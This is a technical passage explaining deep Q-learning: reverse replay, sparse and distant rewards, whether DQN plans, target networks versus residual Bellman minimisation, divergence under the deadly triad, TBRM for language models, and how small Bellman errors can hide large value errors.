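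Lee and colleagues encountered a more severe version of this problem. Strict reverse updating is highly unstable in deep networks, because consecutive screens get similar values and overestimates compound as the algorithm takes one maximum after another. They therefore blend each value passed back with the network's existing estimate. In a maze experiment, they displayed the agent's coordinates as pictures of handwritten digits so that neighboring positions would look different, and the method worked without blending. In mazes where half the positions were walls, its median route after 100,000 steps was 2.3 times as long as the shortest route, compared with 16.6 times for ordinary DQN. Random replay learns somewhat more slowly than reverse updating but is more stable.

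### Rewards that are far away

Discounting limits how far back a reward can usefully guide decisions. With DQN's γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its value. At 15 decisions a second, 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play. A reward 1,000 steps away, a little over a minute, counts for about 0.00004 of its value.

A small value can still guide a choice if it is larger than the values of the alternatives. Suppose one action leads to a reward in 100 steps and another wastes a step first. Their values are 0.366 and 0.362, so an error of 0.005 in the network's estimates could reverse their order. The estimates have to separate actions this close in value all along the route. A nearby reward can also outweigh a larger one further off. For example, 1 point now is worth more than 2 points in 100 steps, which come to 0.73.

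This fits the 2013 results, where DQN trailed the human player most on the games that Mnih and colleagues say require strategies over long time scales. Raising γ would give distant rewards more weight, but the errors in a table would then shrink more slowly, as the convergence bound showed.

### Rewards the agent never reaches

A reward has to occur before any update can pass it back. If the agent in the corridor had 18 actions at each step and only one moved it forward, random play would reach the exit about once in 1.9 million (18⁵) attempts. Until the agent first reaches the exit, every target is 0, so the predictions stay at 0 and match everything it has observed.

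Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which DQN scored essentially nothing, is close to this situation. Its hero explores a labyrinth of rooms, and the first reward is a key. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016), the player must go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder to collect it. Many sequences of joystick moves would do this, so the odds are better than for an exact combination, but DQN's random exploration almost never finds one that works. The game also doesn't penalize standing still, whereas an idle player soon loses in Breakout or Pong. Human beginners don't explore at random, because anyone who has seen a ladder knows to press up or down on it.

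Hosu and Rebedea started each training episode from one of 100 game states saved during a person's play, chosen at random. Some of these states were close enough to a reward for random play to reach it, like starting the corridor agent at the fourth step. Training could then carry the value back to earlier positions. The agent did substantially better than a random player and earlier methods. However, the tests also began from the saved states, so we can't tell from the scores whether it could find the key from the normal start.

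Later agents reached the rewards without such help by exploring more deliberately. Agent57, which passed the human benchmark even on this game, generates its own bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Training can pass this bonus back to earlier decisions before the agent has scored any points, and the bonus leads the agent towards the parts of the game where the real rewards are.

### The tunnel and the value curves

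In games where rewards come often enough, DQN can behave as if it were thinking ahead. The best-known example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The 2015 paper reports that DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and destroy many bricks while the player does very little. The paper presents this as a relatively long-term strategy because most of the reward comes after the tunnel is finished.

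The network's predicted values appear to reflect this payoff before it arrives. While the agent is still clearing the lowest bricks, the predicted value is about 17. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through, and passes 23 once it has. In the paper's Pong rally, the predicted value keeps rising after the agent returns the ball, until the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen and a point is certain.

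A rising prediction is evidence of foresight in the sense that the network's output depends on future rewards. It is weak evidence of planning, though, because the corridor table contains only five numbers and its values also rise, from 0.6561 to 1, as the agent approaches the exit.

The way DQN chooses a move is also evidence that it doesn't plan. The program runs the network once and picks the action with the largest output. It never generates a possible next screen or compares courses of action beyond the next move. Plaat describes a traditional chess program as combining a search function, which simulates how human players look ahead in their heads, with an evaluation function, which scores a position. In Plaat's comparison of game-playing methods, DQN has an evaluation function but no search.

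Suppose someone removes the reward at the end of the corridor and tells the agent. A program that looks ahead can immediately work out that the first step is now worth 0, but the table has no way to use the information. If the agent learns in the order of play, the first step keeps its value of 0.6561 through four more episodes and drops to 0 only in the fifth, because the change moves back one step per episode, just as it did when the agent first learned about the reward.

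### Whether replay counts as planning

There is a good argument that planning occurs outside the part of the process this comparison covers. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines planning as any use of extra computation to improve predictions or behavior without new data. Replaying the corridor episode in reverse fits this definition, because the agent works out the value of the first step without taking another step.

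They support the definition by comparing replay with a learned *model*, a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. An agent can use a model to generate imaginary experience and train on it, an approach called Dyna that researchers usually count as planning. If the model is perfect for every transition observed so far, and the agent queries it only about those transitions, the model returns exactly what the replay memory holds, so the updates are identical. If Dyna counts as planning in this case, it is hard to argue that replay does not. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that DQN fits the general scheme of a model-based algorithm, provided one stretches "model" to include a replay memory.

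Their experiments support this. In a small grid world, extra updates per step of play helped a replay agent and a Dyna agent about equally. On Atari, a version of Rainbow, the improved DQN, scored higher than an agent that trained on the output of a learned model of the game, while using less experience and computation. *Organizing Experience* (2018) also treats replay as a kind of planning, but points out that a model, unlike a memory, can supply the likely predecessors of any chosen state, which lets the agent spread new information backwards much faster.

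Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge a larger difference, which is that a replay memory provides no information about transitions it does not contain. In a rich environment the agent's current state will usually not be in the memory, and even if it is, the memory records only what followed on that occasion. Replay therefore can't help the agent compare possible futures from its current state. To show the effect of this limitation, the researchers gave an agent in a four-room grid world a learned model and had it search several steps ahead before each move, using Q-learning's values at the end of each line of search. The agent performed better when it searched deeper.

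The definition is also very broad. It would cover an image classifier's second pass through the same labeled photographs, which is extra computation without new data, but few people would call that planning. The dispute is partly about the word "planning". During training, DQN does something close to classical dynamic programming on remembered transitions. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, DQN no longer uses the replay memory, and choosing a move involves no planning even by van Hasselt's definition.

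### Changing the game

If the Breakout agent has learned what a tunnel is for, it should be able to use one anywhere in the wall. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, tested this by rebuilding Breakout with an editable board. They set up walls in which a single brick stood between the ball and a finished tunnel, repeated this for every brick position, and measured how quickly the agent hit that last brick. The agents sent the ball to the same few places whatever the board looked like. One trained for 10 million steps favored the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million favored the center column. Both played well and coped well with balls launched at unfamiliar angles, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the result.

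The test shows that an agent that plays at a high level can dig tunnels reliably out of a habit tied to one part of the screen. These agents learned with PPO, not Q-learning, so the test doesn't refute the claim about DQN. But DQN's videos and value curves can't rule out such a habit, because they come from ordinary games, where habit and understanding would look the same.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, have a similar weakness. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used them to study a strong Breakout agent and reported that it switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, after which the tunnel's location stays highlighted until the tunnel is complete. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) took a screen with a highlighted tunnel and mirrored the wall, in one case together with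 the ball and paddle. If the highlighting had meant that the agent was aiming at the tunnel, it should have moved to the other side with the tunnel, but the pattern did not carry over to the mirrored screens. Their agent was not a DQN either. They also collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and found further experimental evidence for only three.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested DQN directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered the Atari console's memory to produce variations of the games, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. They tested DQN and several other agents on these versions without further training, and recruited about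 130 people to play 15 of the games in both their original and altered forms.

People did much better on 11 of the altered games, somewhat better on two, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse only on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The agents' scores fell on most of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and DQN and the others did worse. An agent that had worked out how to cross a road should also be able to cross when the cars are parked, but DQN had learned values only for screens full of moving traffic, so its estimates for a road with parked cars were extrapolations.

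In Pong, a policy can choose the right actions for the wrong reason. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle and played worse when the researchers hid it or changed how it moved. In a normal game, such an agent's value curve would look sensible, rising as the ball approached the opponent's edge and falling before the agent missed.

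An agent that plans could also transfer poorly if its model of the game were wrong, so poor transfer doesn't prove a lack of planning. IMPALA also chooses its moves without a model, yet its average across all the variations stayed above the human benchmark. How well a policy handles changes to the game is therefore partly separate from whether the agent looks ahead. The result does show that DQN can score highly on a game with only a very narrow grasp of it.

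### Plans inside agents trained without a model

Recent work on Sokoban shows that an agent with no model may still be able to look ahead when it chooses a move. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, which has no explicit model of the game, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

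The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Both kinds of probe were far more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed as the network kept computing. Sometimes the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

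Reading a plan out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the path to take. When they made this change in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behavior. FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), which reproduced and extended the original work on DRC, also reports that recurrent networks learn to plan in Sokoban.

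These results remove one argument against planning in DQN, but they provide little evidence that it plans. DRC is a recurrent network that passes its internal state through the same layers three times before every move and carries that state over to the next move, so it can store a plan and revise it. DQN runs each stack of pictures through its few layers once and carries nothing over to the next stack. Making it wait would add no computation to its choice of move. Bush and colleagues do report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a much deeper network without recurrence, so recurrence may not be essential. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Testing this in DQN would take the same kind of experiment, with probes for the ball's future path in Breakout and interventions that change where the paddle goes.

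## Why are the targets held fixed instead of the error being minimised directly?

In every update, DQN treats the target as a constant, even though a recent copy of the same network produced it. The weights affect the Bellman error through both the prediction and the target, and gradient descent normally accounts for both. In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed a method that does this. It has convergence guarantees that DQN lacks, but it learns slowly, and its simplest form settles on the wrong values in a random environment.

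### One missing term

Suppose for now that there is no target network, so the current weights θ produce both the prediction and the target. For a record with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Let ∇ stand for the list of a prediction's sensitivities to each weight. The two updates are

semi-gradient: θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q(s,a)

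residual: θ ← θ + αδ [ ∇Q(s,a) − γ∇ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The residual update is gradient descent on ½δ², where δ is the difference between the target and the prediction. The semi-gradient update leaves out the term that comes from differentiating the target, which would move the target towards the prediction. Programmers call this stopping the gradient, and it is also used in image learning and in learned models of an environment.

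The corridor from the previous section shows what the extra term does. Suppose the values are in a table, γ is 0.9, and the agent has learned that the fifth step is worth 1 but still values the fourth at 0. The error at the fourth step is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the semi-gradient update raises the fourth value to 0.45 and leaves the fifth unchanged. The residual update makes the same change to the fourth value but also lowers the fifth from 1 to 0.595. Both changes reduce the error, but the fifth value was already correct, so the agent then has to relearn it from the observed reward.

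In this corridor the damage is temporary, because gradient descent eventually reaches the correct table. Nothing is random and the table can hold any values, so only the correct table brings every error to zero.

### Why DQN does not descend a fixed loss

The semi-gradient update might still be gradient descent on some other loss that nobody has written down. A simple test rules this out. On any smooth loss, the rate at which one weight changes the slope for another equals the rate at which the second changes the slope for the first. In the two-state example, where A leads to B and B pays 1, the semi-gradient pushes on the two table entries are proportional to

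push on Q(A): 0.9 × Q(B) − Q(A)

push on Q(B): 1 − Q(B)

Raising Q(B) by 0.1 increases the push on Q(A) by 0.09, but raising Q(A) doesn't change the push on Q(B). Because of this asymmetry, the pushes can't be the downhill direction of any fixed loss.

Q-learning with a table of values converges because the Bellman operator is a contraction. That argument fails when a network replaces the table. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, point out that the updates can then oscillate or diverge even without sampling noise.

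With a target network, DQN does gradient descent on an ordinary squared loss between one copy of the weights to the target network and the next. Each copy changes the targets, and therefore the loss, so the training loss can rise while the values improve. New data can also raise it. The corridor agent's loss is 0 until the agent first reaches the exit and finds the reward, and then it rises.

### A coin toss that produces wrong values

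The residual update has a worse problem when the environment is random. The standard example comes from *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018). State A gives no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. The episode ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 1, the true values are 1 for B, 0 for C and 1/2 for A.

Suppose an agent has stored many episodes and chooses its three values to minimize the squared temporal-difference error. Half the episodes go through B and half through C. Writing A, B and C for the values themselves, the average loss per episode is

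L = ½[(B − A)² + (1 − B)²] + ½[(C − A)² + (0 − C)²]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each value is zero. For B this means B − A = 1 − B, so B lies halfway between A and 1. Similarly, C lies halfway between A and 0, and A lies halfway between B and C. Substituting B = (1 + A)/2 and C = A/2 into A = (B + C)/2 gives A = (1 + 2A)/4, so A = 1/2.

| | True values | Values that minimize L |
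|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 3/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 |
| Loss L | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The reward from B is always 1, but minimising the error directly gives B a value of 3/4. More data would not correct this, because the true values have twice the loss of the wrong ones.

The problem is that the loss squares the errors before averaging them. With the true values, the error at A is +1/2 when the episode goes to B and −1/2 when it goes to C. These average to 0, so the Bellman error at A is 0, but their squares average to 1/4. In general, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and here the variance comes from the coin toss at A. The agent can't change the coin, but it can lower the loss by making its values for B and C more alike, which shrinks the variance.

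A correct residual update minimises the square of the average error. The gradient of that square is proportional to the average error multiplied by the average sensitivity of the error to the weights, and one observed next state is not enough to estimate both averages independently. The error is +1/2 when the episode goes to B and −1/2 when it goes to C, so the residual update always pushes B down and C up, and the pushes never cancel.

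They do cancel if the agent takes the same action in A twice, computes the error from one outcome, and applies the extra term to the other. A positive error is then equally likely to push down B or C, and a negative error is equally likely to push up either one. Researchers call the need for this second outcome the *double-sampling problem*. In a game, the agent would have to return to the same state and act again, which is possible only with a simulator that can save and restore the state.

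The semi-gradient update needs only one sample because it uses the outcome only once, in δ. At the true values, the errors of +1/2 and −1/2 at A cancel over many episodes, while the values of B and C move only towards the rewards received from those states.

Removing the coin toss does not always remove the bias. Suppose there are two starting states, one that always leads to B and one that always leads to C, but they look identical on the screen. The network must give both the same value A, so the loss is again L and is again minimised at 3/4 and 1/4. A second sample would not help, because it would always be the same as the first. This could happen in DQN, since four stacked pictures sometimes fail to distinguish two positions in a game.

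Gradient temporal-difference methods replace the second sample with a second network that learns to predict the average error for each state and action. Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* that differentiating the target as well doubles the computation, and that the additional network takes up memory.

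### Slow learning without any randomness

Even in a deterministic tabular problem, where residual learning reaches the right values, it can be too slow to be practical. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, calculated that the time Q-learning needs grows in proportion to the length of a chain of states, while the time residual learning needs grows with the square of the length. A chain ten times as long takes Q-learning about ten times as many steps and residual learning about a hundred times as many.

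Minimising the error directly is slow because the loss is almost flat in some directions and steep in others. Suppose γ is 1 and every value along a corridor is too high by the same amount. The errors between neighbouring steps are all 0, and only the last step, where the value is compared with the observed reward alone, has an error. The loss therefore changes little when all the values shift together, and gradient descent corrects them slowly. A larger learning rate would be unstable in the steep directions. For a long loop of states, Wang and Ueda find that the steepest curvature is (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)² times the shallowest, which is about 40,000 with DQN's γ of 0.99.

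Wang and Ueda combined the two updates in an agent called C-DQN. For each record, it computes both DQN's loss and the squared error with the current network on both sides of the Bellman equation, then trains on the larger. When the program copies the weights into the target network, the two losses become equal, so the larger one cannot rise and the loss keeps falling across copies. C-DQN learned several difficult Atari games that DQN failed to solve, and it worked with γ as high as 0.9998. But the analysis assumes a deterministic environment, so it does not deal with the bias in the coin-toss example.

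### When the semi-gradient update diverges

The semi-gradient update has the opposite weakness. It finds the right values when each state has its own table entry, but with shared weights it can move away from them indefinitely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Two states share one weight w, and their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

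If the agent updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w and its prediction is w. The sensitivity of the prediction to w is 1, so each update changes the weight by

α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

When γ is above 1/2, this has the same sign as w, so any nonzero weight moves further from 0. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200. Each update moves the first value towards its target, but moves the target 1.8 times as far in the same direction.

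In the same example, the residual update includes the target's derivative with respect to the weight w, which is 2γ, and so changes w by −α(2γ − 1)²w. With the same settings, each update multiplies w by 0.936, so w shrinks towards 0.

The divergence requires three conditions at once, which Sutton and Barto named the *deadly triad*:

- *Function approximation.* The two values share a weight, unlike the entries in a table.
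- *Bootstrapping.* The target uses the estimate for the second state. If the agent used observed returns, which are all 0, w would go to 0.
- *Off-policy data.* The agent updates the first state without updating the second as often as it would visit it in ordinary play.

Suppose the second state leads back to itself for many steps before the episode ends. Its error is then 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w. Its value changes by 2 for each unit of w, so one update changes w by −0.4αw. An update of the first state changes w by +0.8αw. The weight therefore shrinks if the agent updates the second state more than twice as often as the first, as it would if it trained on each state in proportion to how often it visited that state.

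DQN meets all three conditions. In Wang and Ueda's general account, the error grows if updates keep raising the discounted target by more than the prediction and nothing else holds the next value in place. In DQN, successive screens look alike and γ is close to 1, so an update that raises the prediction tends to raise the target by almost as much.

In the two-state example, the weight still grows without limit when a target network is used, but once per copy instead of at every update. With the target network frozen at w = 1 and γ = 0.9, training only the first state brings w up to 1.8. After the next copy, the target is 3.24.

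### How often deep Q-learning diverges in practice

To find out how serious this is for real networks, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They varied the source of the target, the number of observed rewards used before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly replay favored records with large errors. With rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.99, every true value lies between −100 and 100, so they counted a run as "softly divergent" if any of the network's estimates fell outside that range.

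When the current network supplied the targets, 61% of runs were softly divergent. This fell to 33% when an older copy, the target network, chose the next action but the current network still supplied its value. Training was most stable when the target network supplied the value.

No run diverged without limit, meaning that its values became too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often exceeded a million but usually fell back below 100 later. The researchers reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding one more learnable parameter, after which the values grew as before but then returned to 0. Soft divergence was rarer when the targets included more observed rewards before bootstrapping, and more common when replay strongly favored large errors. It was also more common in larger networks. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because a very flexible network can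 behave more like a table.

The 61% is an average over many settings, some chosen to cause problems, so it is not the failure rate of the DQN that Mnih and colleagues published, which has a target network and draws its records uniformly. But a limit of 100 is generous. An agent would have to score on every step forever to earn a return that high, so a run could have badly inflated values and still stay under the limit. Wang and Ueda also report that DQN diverged and stopped working in some of their own experiments. On this evidence, extreme estimates are common without a target network, but permanent divergence is rare.

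### What theory says about target networks

For years the case for target networks was mostly empirical. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved that target networks can make Q-learning converge with off-policy data when it is linear, meaning that each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. But the proof needed a penalty on large weights and a step that keeps the weights within set limits, and the penalty shifts the answer the method converges to. Several results from 2026 go further.

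Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, studied how often to copy the weights. They treat the updates between two copies as an inner loop, which completes one step of an outer loop, an approximate application of T. If the largest error before an outer step is E, and the inner loop misses its own goal by η on average, the expected largest error afterwards is at most

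γE + η

Early in training, an inaccurate inner loop does little harm. With γ = 0.9, E = 10 and η = 0.5, the bound falls from 10 to 9.5. Once E is down to 1, the same η gives a bound of 1.4, which no longer guarantees progress. The inner loop must therefore become more accurate as the values improve, which requires more updates between copies. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the best interval grows by a constant factor of γ^(−2/3) with each copy, or about 7% at γ = 0.9 and 0.7% at γ = 0.99. A fixed interval like DQN's needs more data than this growing interval, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

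The theorem applies to tables, with bounded rewards and a minimum chance of visiting every state and action. A neural network trained on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing task, showed the same trade-off. With short intervals, training sometimes failed completely. With medium ones, the network learned quickly and then stalled, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded.

A table would converge without a target network, so this result explains how to use one efficiently rather than why DQN needs one. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) addresses a case in which ordinary Q-learning can fail. A linear method usually cannot represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation exactly, so it uses the closest values it can represent. Projected value iteration computes this closest fit exactly at each step. Lee proves that if projected value iteration is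 stable for every possible sequence of action choices in the maximum, and the learning rate is small enough, then linear Q-learning converges to the projected solution whenever the interval between copies is long enough. Unlike the 2021 proof, this one leaves the algorithm unchanged and has no leftover error.

The stability condition does not always hold. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, if the agent samples both states equally often, both targets are 1.8 times the frozen weight, and the closest fit to them multiplies the weight by 1.08. Projected value iteration is therefore unstable, and no interval between copies can fix it. Even when Lee's conditions hold, the projected solution may differ from the true values, because the features may be unable to represent them.

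Neural networks need different arguments. In *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, Van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026) allow nonlinear estimates and any interval between copies. They assume that each step of the inner loop shrinks the distance between any two sets of weights to at most q times its previous value, and that changing the frozen target by one unit moves the result of a step by at most L. The learner settles near a single solution if L is smaller than 1 − q by a small margin that allows for sampling noise. This condition does not depend on the interval. Longer intervals speed up convergence per copy but do not reduce the final error.

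This seems to conflict with Lee's result that a longer interval can make the method converge, but van der Werf and colleagues give only a sufficient condition, so a learner that doesn't meet it may still converge. They prove that the condition can hold for linear estimates but only assume it for neural networks. They also assume that each record is an independent sample, although the steps of a game depend on one another.

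Settai and colleagues prove convergence for an idealized neural network trained without a target network. It has two layers and infinitely many hidden units, and it is trained with a penalty on large weights and random noise added to every update. At any moment, the current targets define a best fit. The noise and penalty pull the network towards that fit, but each change in the network also moves the fit. If the pull is strong enough to outpace this movement, training converges exponentially fast to a unique solution. The learned values are biased, however, and the bound on this bias grows with the amount of noise. A version of the theorem also covers soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

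None of these theorems covers DQN as people use it, with a deep network of ordinary width, a hard maximum, replayed data from changing policies and an optimizer like RMSProp.

### Removing the target network

Switching off the target network in the 2015 experiments lowered the score by 17% to 72%, depending on the game. More recent networks depend on it less. Vincent and colleagues tested DQN with layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer to keep it in a steady range. Across 15 Atari games, removing the target network lowered average performance over the course of training by 10%. They still stop the gradient at the target, so this is semi-gradient learning with a target that moves at every update, not residual learning.

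They then recovered the lost performance by freezing only a very small part of the network. Their network has a shared body and ten final layers, or "heads", each computing a set of action values from the body's features. The first head is frozen, the second trains on targets from the first, the third on targets from the second, and so on, so each update trains nine successive applications of T. At regular intervals, each head copies the weights of the next one. This agent performed 6% better than the version with a full target network, while using about as many parameters as the version without one. Performance declined slightly with 50 heads, possibly because the shared features could not support that many.

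These results show that a full second copy of the network is unnecessary, at least on these games. Freezing even one head helped, however, so they don't show that frozen targets are useless. Vincent and colleagues also list earlier methods that dropped the target network, which later researchers improved by restoring it.

### Residual methods for control

Residual learning is true gradient descent, so according to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with a neural network and off-policy data. This is a serious advantage, but most of the theory concerns predicting the returns of a fixed policy, and the maximum in the optimality equation makes the problem harder.

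*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) describes the loss in that case. For linear estimates, the loss is made up of convex quadratic pieces, one for each choice of best actions, which meet where two actions tie. The whole loss is continuous but not convex, and it has no ordinary gradient where the pieces meet. Lee and Yang use a generalized gradient that is defined at those points too, and show that their method can settle only on stationary points, where this gradient gives no direction of improvement. With a smooth approximation to the maximum, ordinary gradient descent also converges.

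A stationary point of Lee and Yang's loss is always the best solution in a table, where their gradient is zero only if the Bellman error is zero everywhere, but it may not be when the features are limited. Their loss uses the exact average over next states, which avoids the bias in the coin-toss example but requires knowledge that a learner usually lacks. Lee and Yang acknowledge that residual methods are often less efficient in practice and harder to use without a model of the environment. Fujimoto and colleagues also showed in experiments that a low Bellman error can be a poor guide to accuracy when the data are incomplete.

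### Residual training for language models

The double-sampling problem does not arise with language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so a second sample would be identical to the first.

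Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use this to train models on mathematics problems. They treat the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each token, as action values. The reward r depends on whether the final answer is correct, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from drifting away from its original version. The method, TBRM, adds up the Bellman errors of all the tokens in an answer and squares the sum. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum is zero when

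log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer) = r/β − V(prompt)

Here π is the new model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the original model's, and V(prompt) is the value that the new model's logits assign to the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2 under the original model. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 1. The equation holds for both answers when V is 0.62 and the new probabilities are 0.73 for the right answer and 0.27 for the wrong one. A smaller β would shift more probability to the right answer, and Yuan and colleagues use 0.002. If the data contained only one of the two answers, the model could satisfy the equation by changing only V. The probabilities have to change only when the data includes answers with different rewards.

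TBRM differentiates every term that depends on the model and needs neither a target network nor a separate value network. The researchers trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared TBRM with PPO, which trains a separate value network, and GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. With four answers per prompt, the larger model scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher with TBRM than with GRPO. With one answer per prompt, TBRM used a third less memory than PPO and scored higher on three benchmarks, the same on two and lower on one. These differences in accuracy are small, so the experiments support TBRM more for its simplicity and lower resource use than for its scores.

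Yuan and colleagues also prove that TBRM approaches the best policy under the penalty, even when another policy generated the training answers. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal values, that training gets close to the minimum of the loss, and that the data cover the answers good policies would generate. It doesn't require zero error at every token, because errors at different tokens may cancel in the sum. The experiments only weakly tested the off-policy claim, because the model being trained generated fresh answers at each step.

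In Yuan and colleagues' derivation, the squared error avoids the double-sampling problem because appending a token is deterministic. This would also be true of the squared error at each separate token, and they sum over the whole answer mainly because the reward arrives only at the end. A later application to arithmetic, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), attributes this to the sum instead. The distinction matters for models that use tools or hold conversations, because a search result or a person's reply also becomes part of the next state, and the same message can receive different replies. The squared error would then again include variance that the model did not cause but could reduce by distorting its value estimates.

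## Can wrong values satisfy the Bellman equation?

If a table satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action, its values are correct. In practice, training stops with some Bellman error left, and the learner can check the equation only on the steps in its data. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that large value errors can remain in either case. They studied the equation for a fixed target policy, whose values the learner has to estimate.

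### How errors cancel

Suppose an estimate Q equals the true value Q^π plus a value error Δ at each state and action. Substituting this into the Bellman equation adds Δ(s,a) to the left side and γE[Δ(s′,a′)] to the right. The true values satisfy the equation, so they drop out, which leaves

Bellman error at (s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s′,a′)]

The Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the expected discounted value error at the next step. These errors partly cancel when both estimates are too high or both are too low, and add up when one is too high and the other too low.

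For example, let γ be 0.99 and suppose every estimate is 1 too high. The Bellman error is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 everywhere. Now suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the others. In a deterministic environment, the size of the Bellman error is 0.01 when successive value errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, so it averages 1. The Bellman error is a hundred times larger on average, although the value errors are the same size. A constant overestimate would have to reach 100 to produce a Bellman error of 1.

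By the same formula, the value error at one step is the Bellman error there plus γ times the next value error. Expanding each later value error in the same way shows that the value error equals the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the path the target policy takes. With γ = 0.99, if the Bellman errors average 1 in size, the value errors average at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. They average at least 1/1.99, or about 0.5, because a Bellman error can't be larger in size than one value error plus 0.99 times the next. A constant shift in the values reaches the upper bound, and two states that lead to each other, with equal and opposite value errors, reach the lower one.

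To see how close trained networks come to these limits, Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They compared three ways of training. *Residual minimization* uses the residual update. *Fitted Q-evaluation* uses a target network, as DQN does, but for a fixed policy. The Monte Carlo method trains on observed returns. In one test, the data consisted of a single run of 1,000 steps by the target policy, so no relevant step was missing. These are the average errors on HalfCheetah:

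| Method | Bellman error | Value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

The method with the smallest Bellman error had the largest value error, though not on every robot. Monte Carlo had the lowest error of both kinds on Ant and Humanoid. Residual minimization had the largest value error on all five robots, and its ratio reached 77 on Hopper.

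Reducing the Bellman error to zero on this complete run would have given the right values. Gradient descent probably stopped before reaching zero because shifting all the values together barely changes the loss, which also makes residual learning slow on long chains.

### When part of the data is missing

With incomplete data, even a Bellman error of exactly zero is no guarantee. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two states, s₀ and s₁, where s₀ leads to s₁ and every reward is 0. All the true values are therefore 0. Suppose the data contain only the step from s₀ to s₁. For any number C, the values

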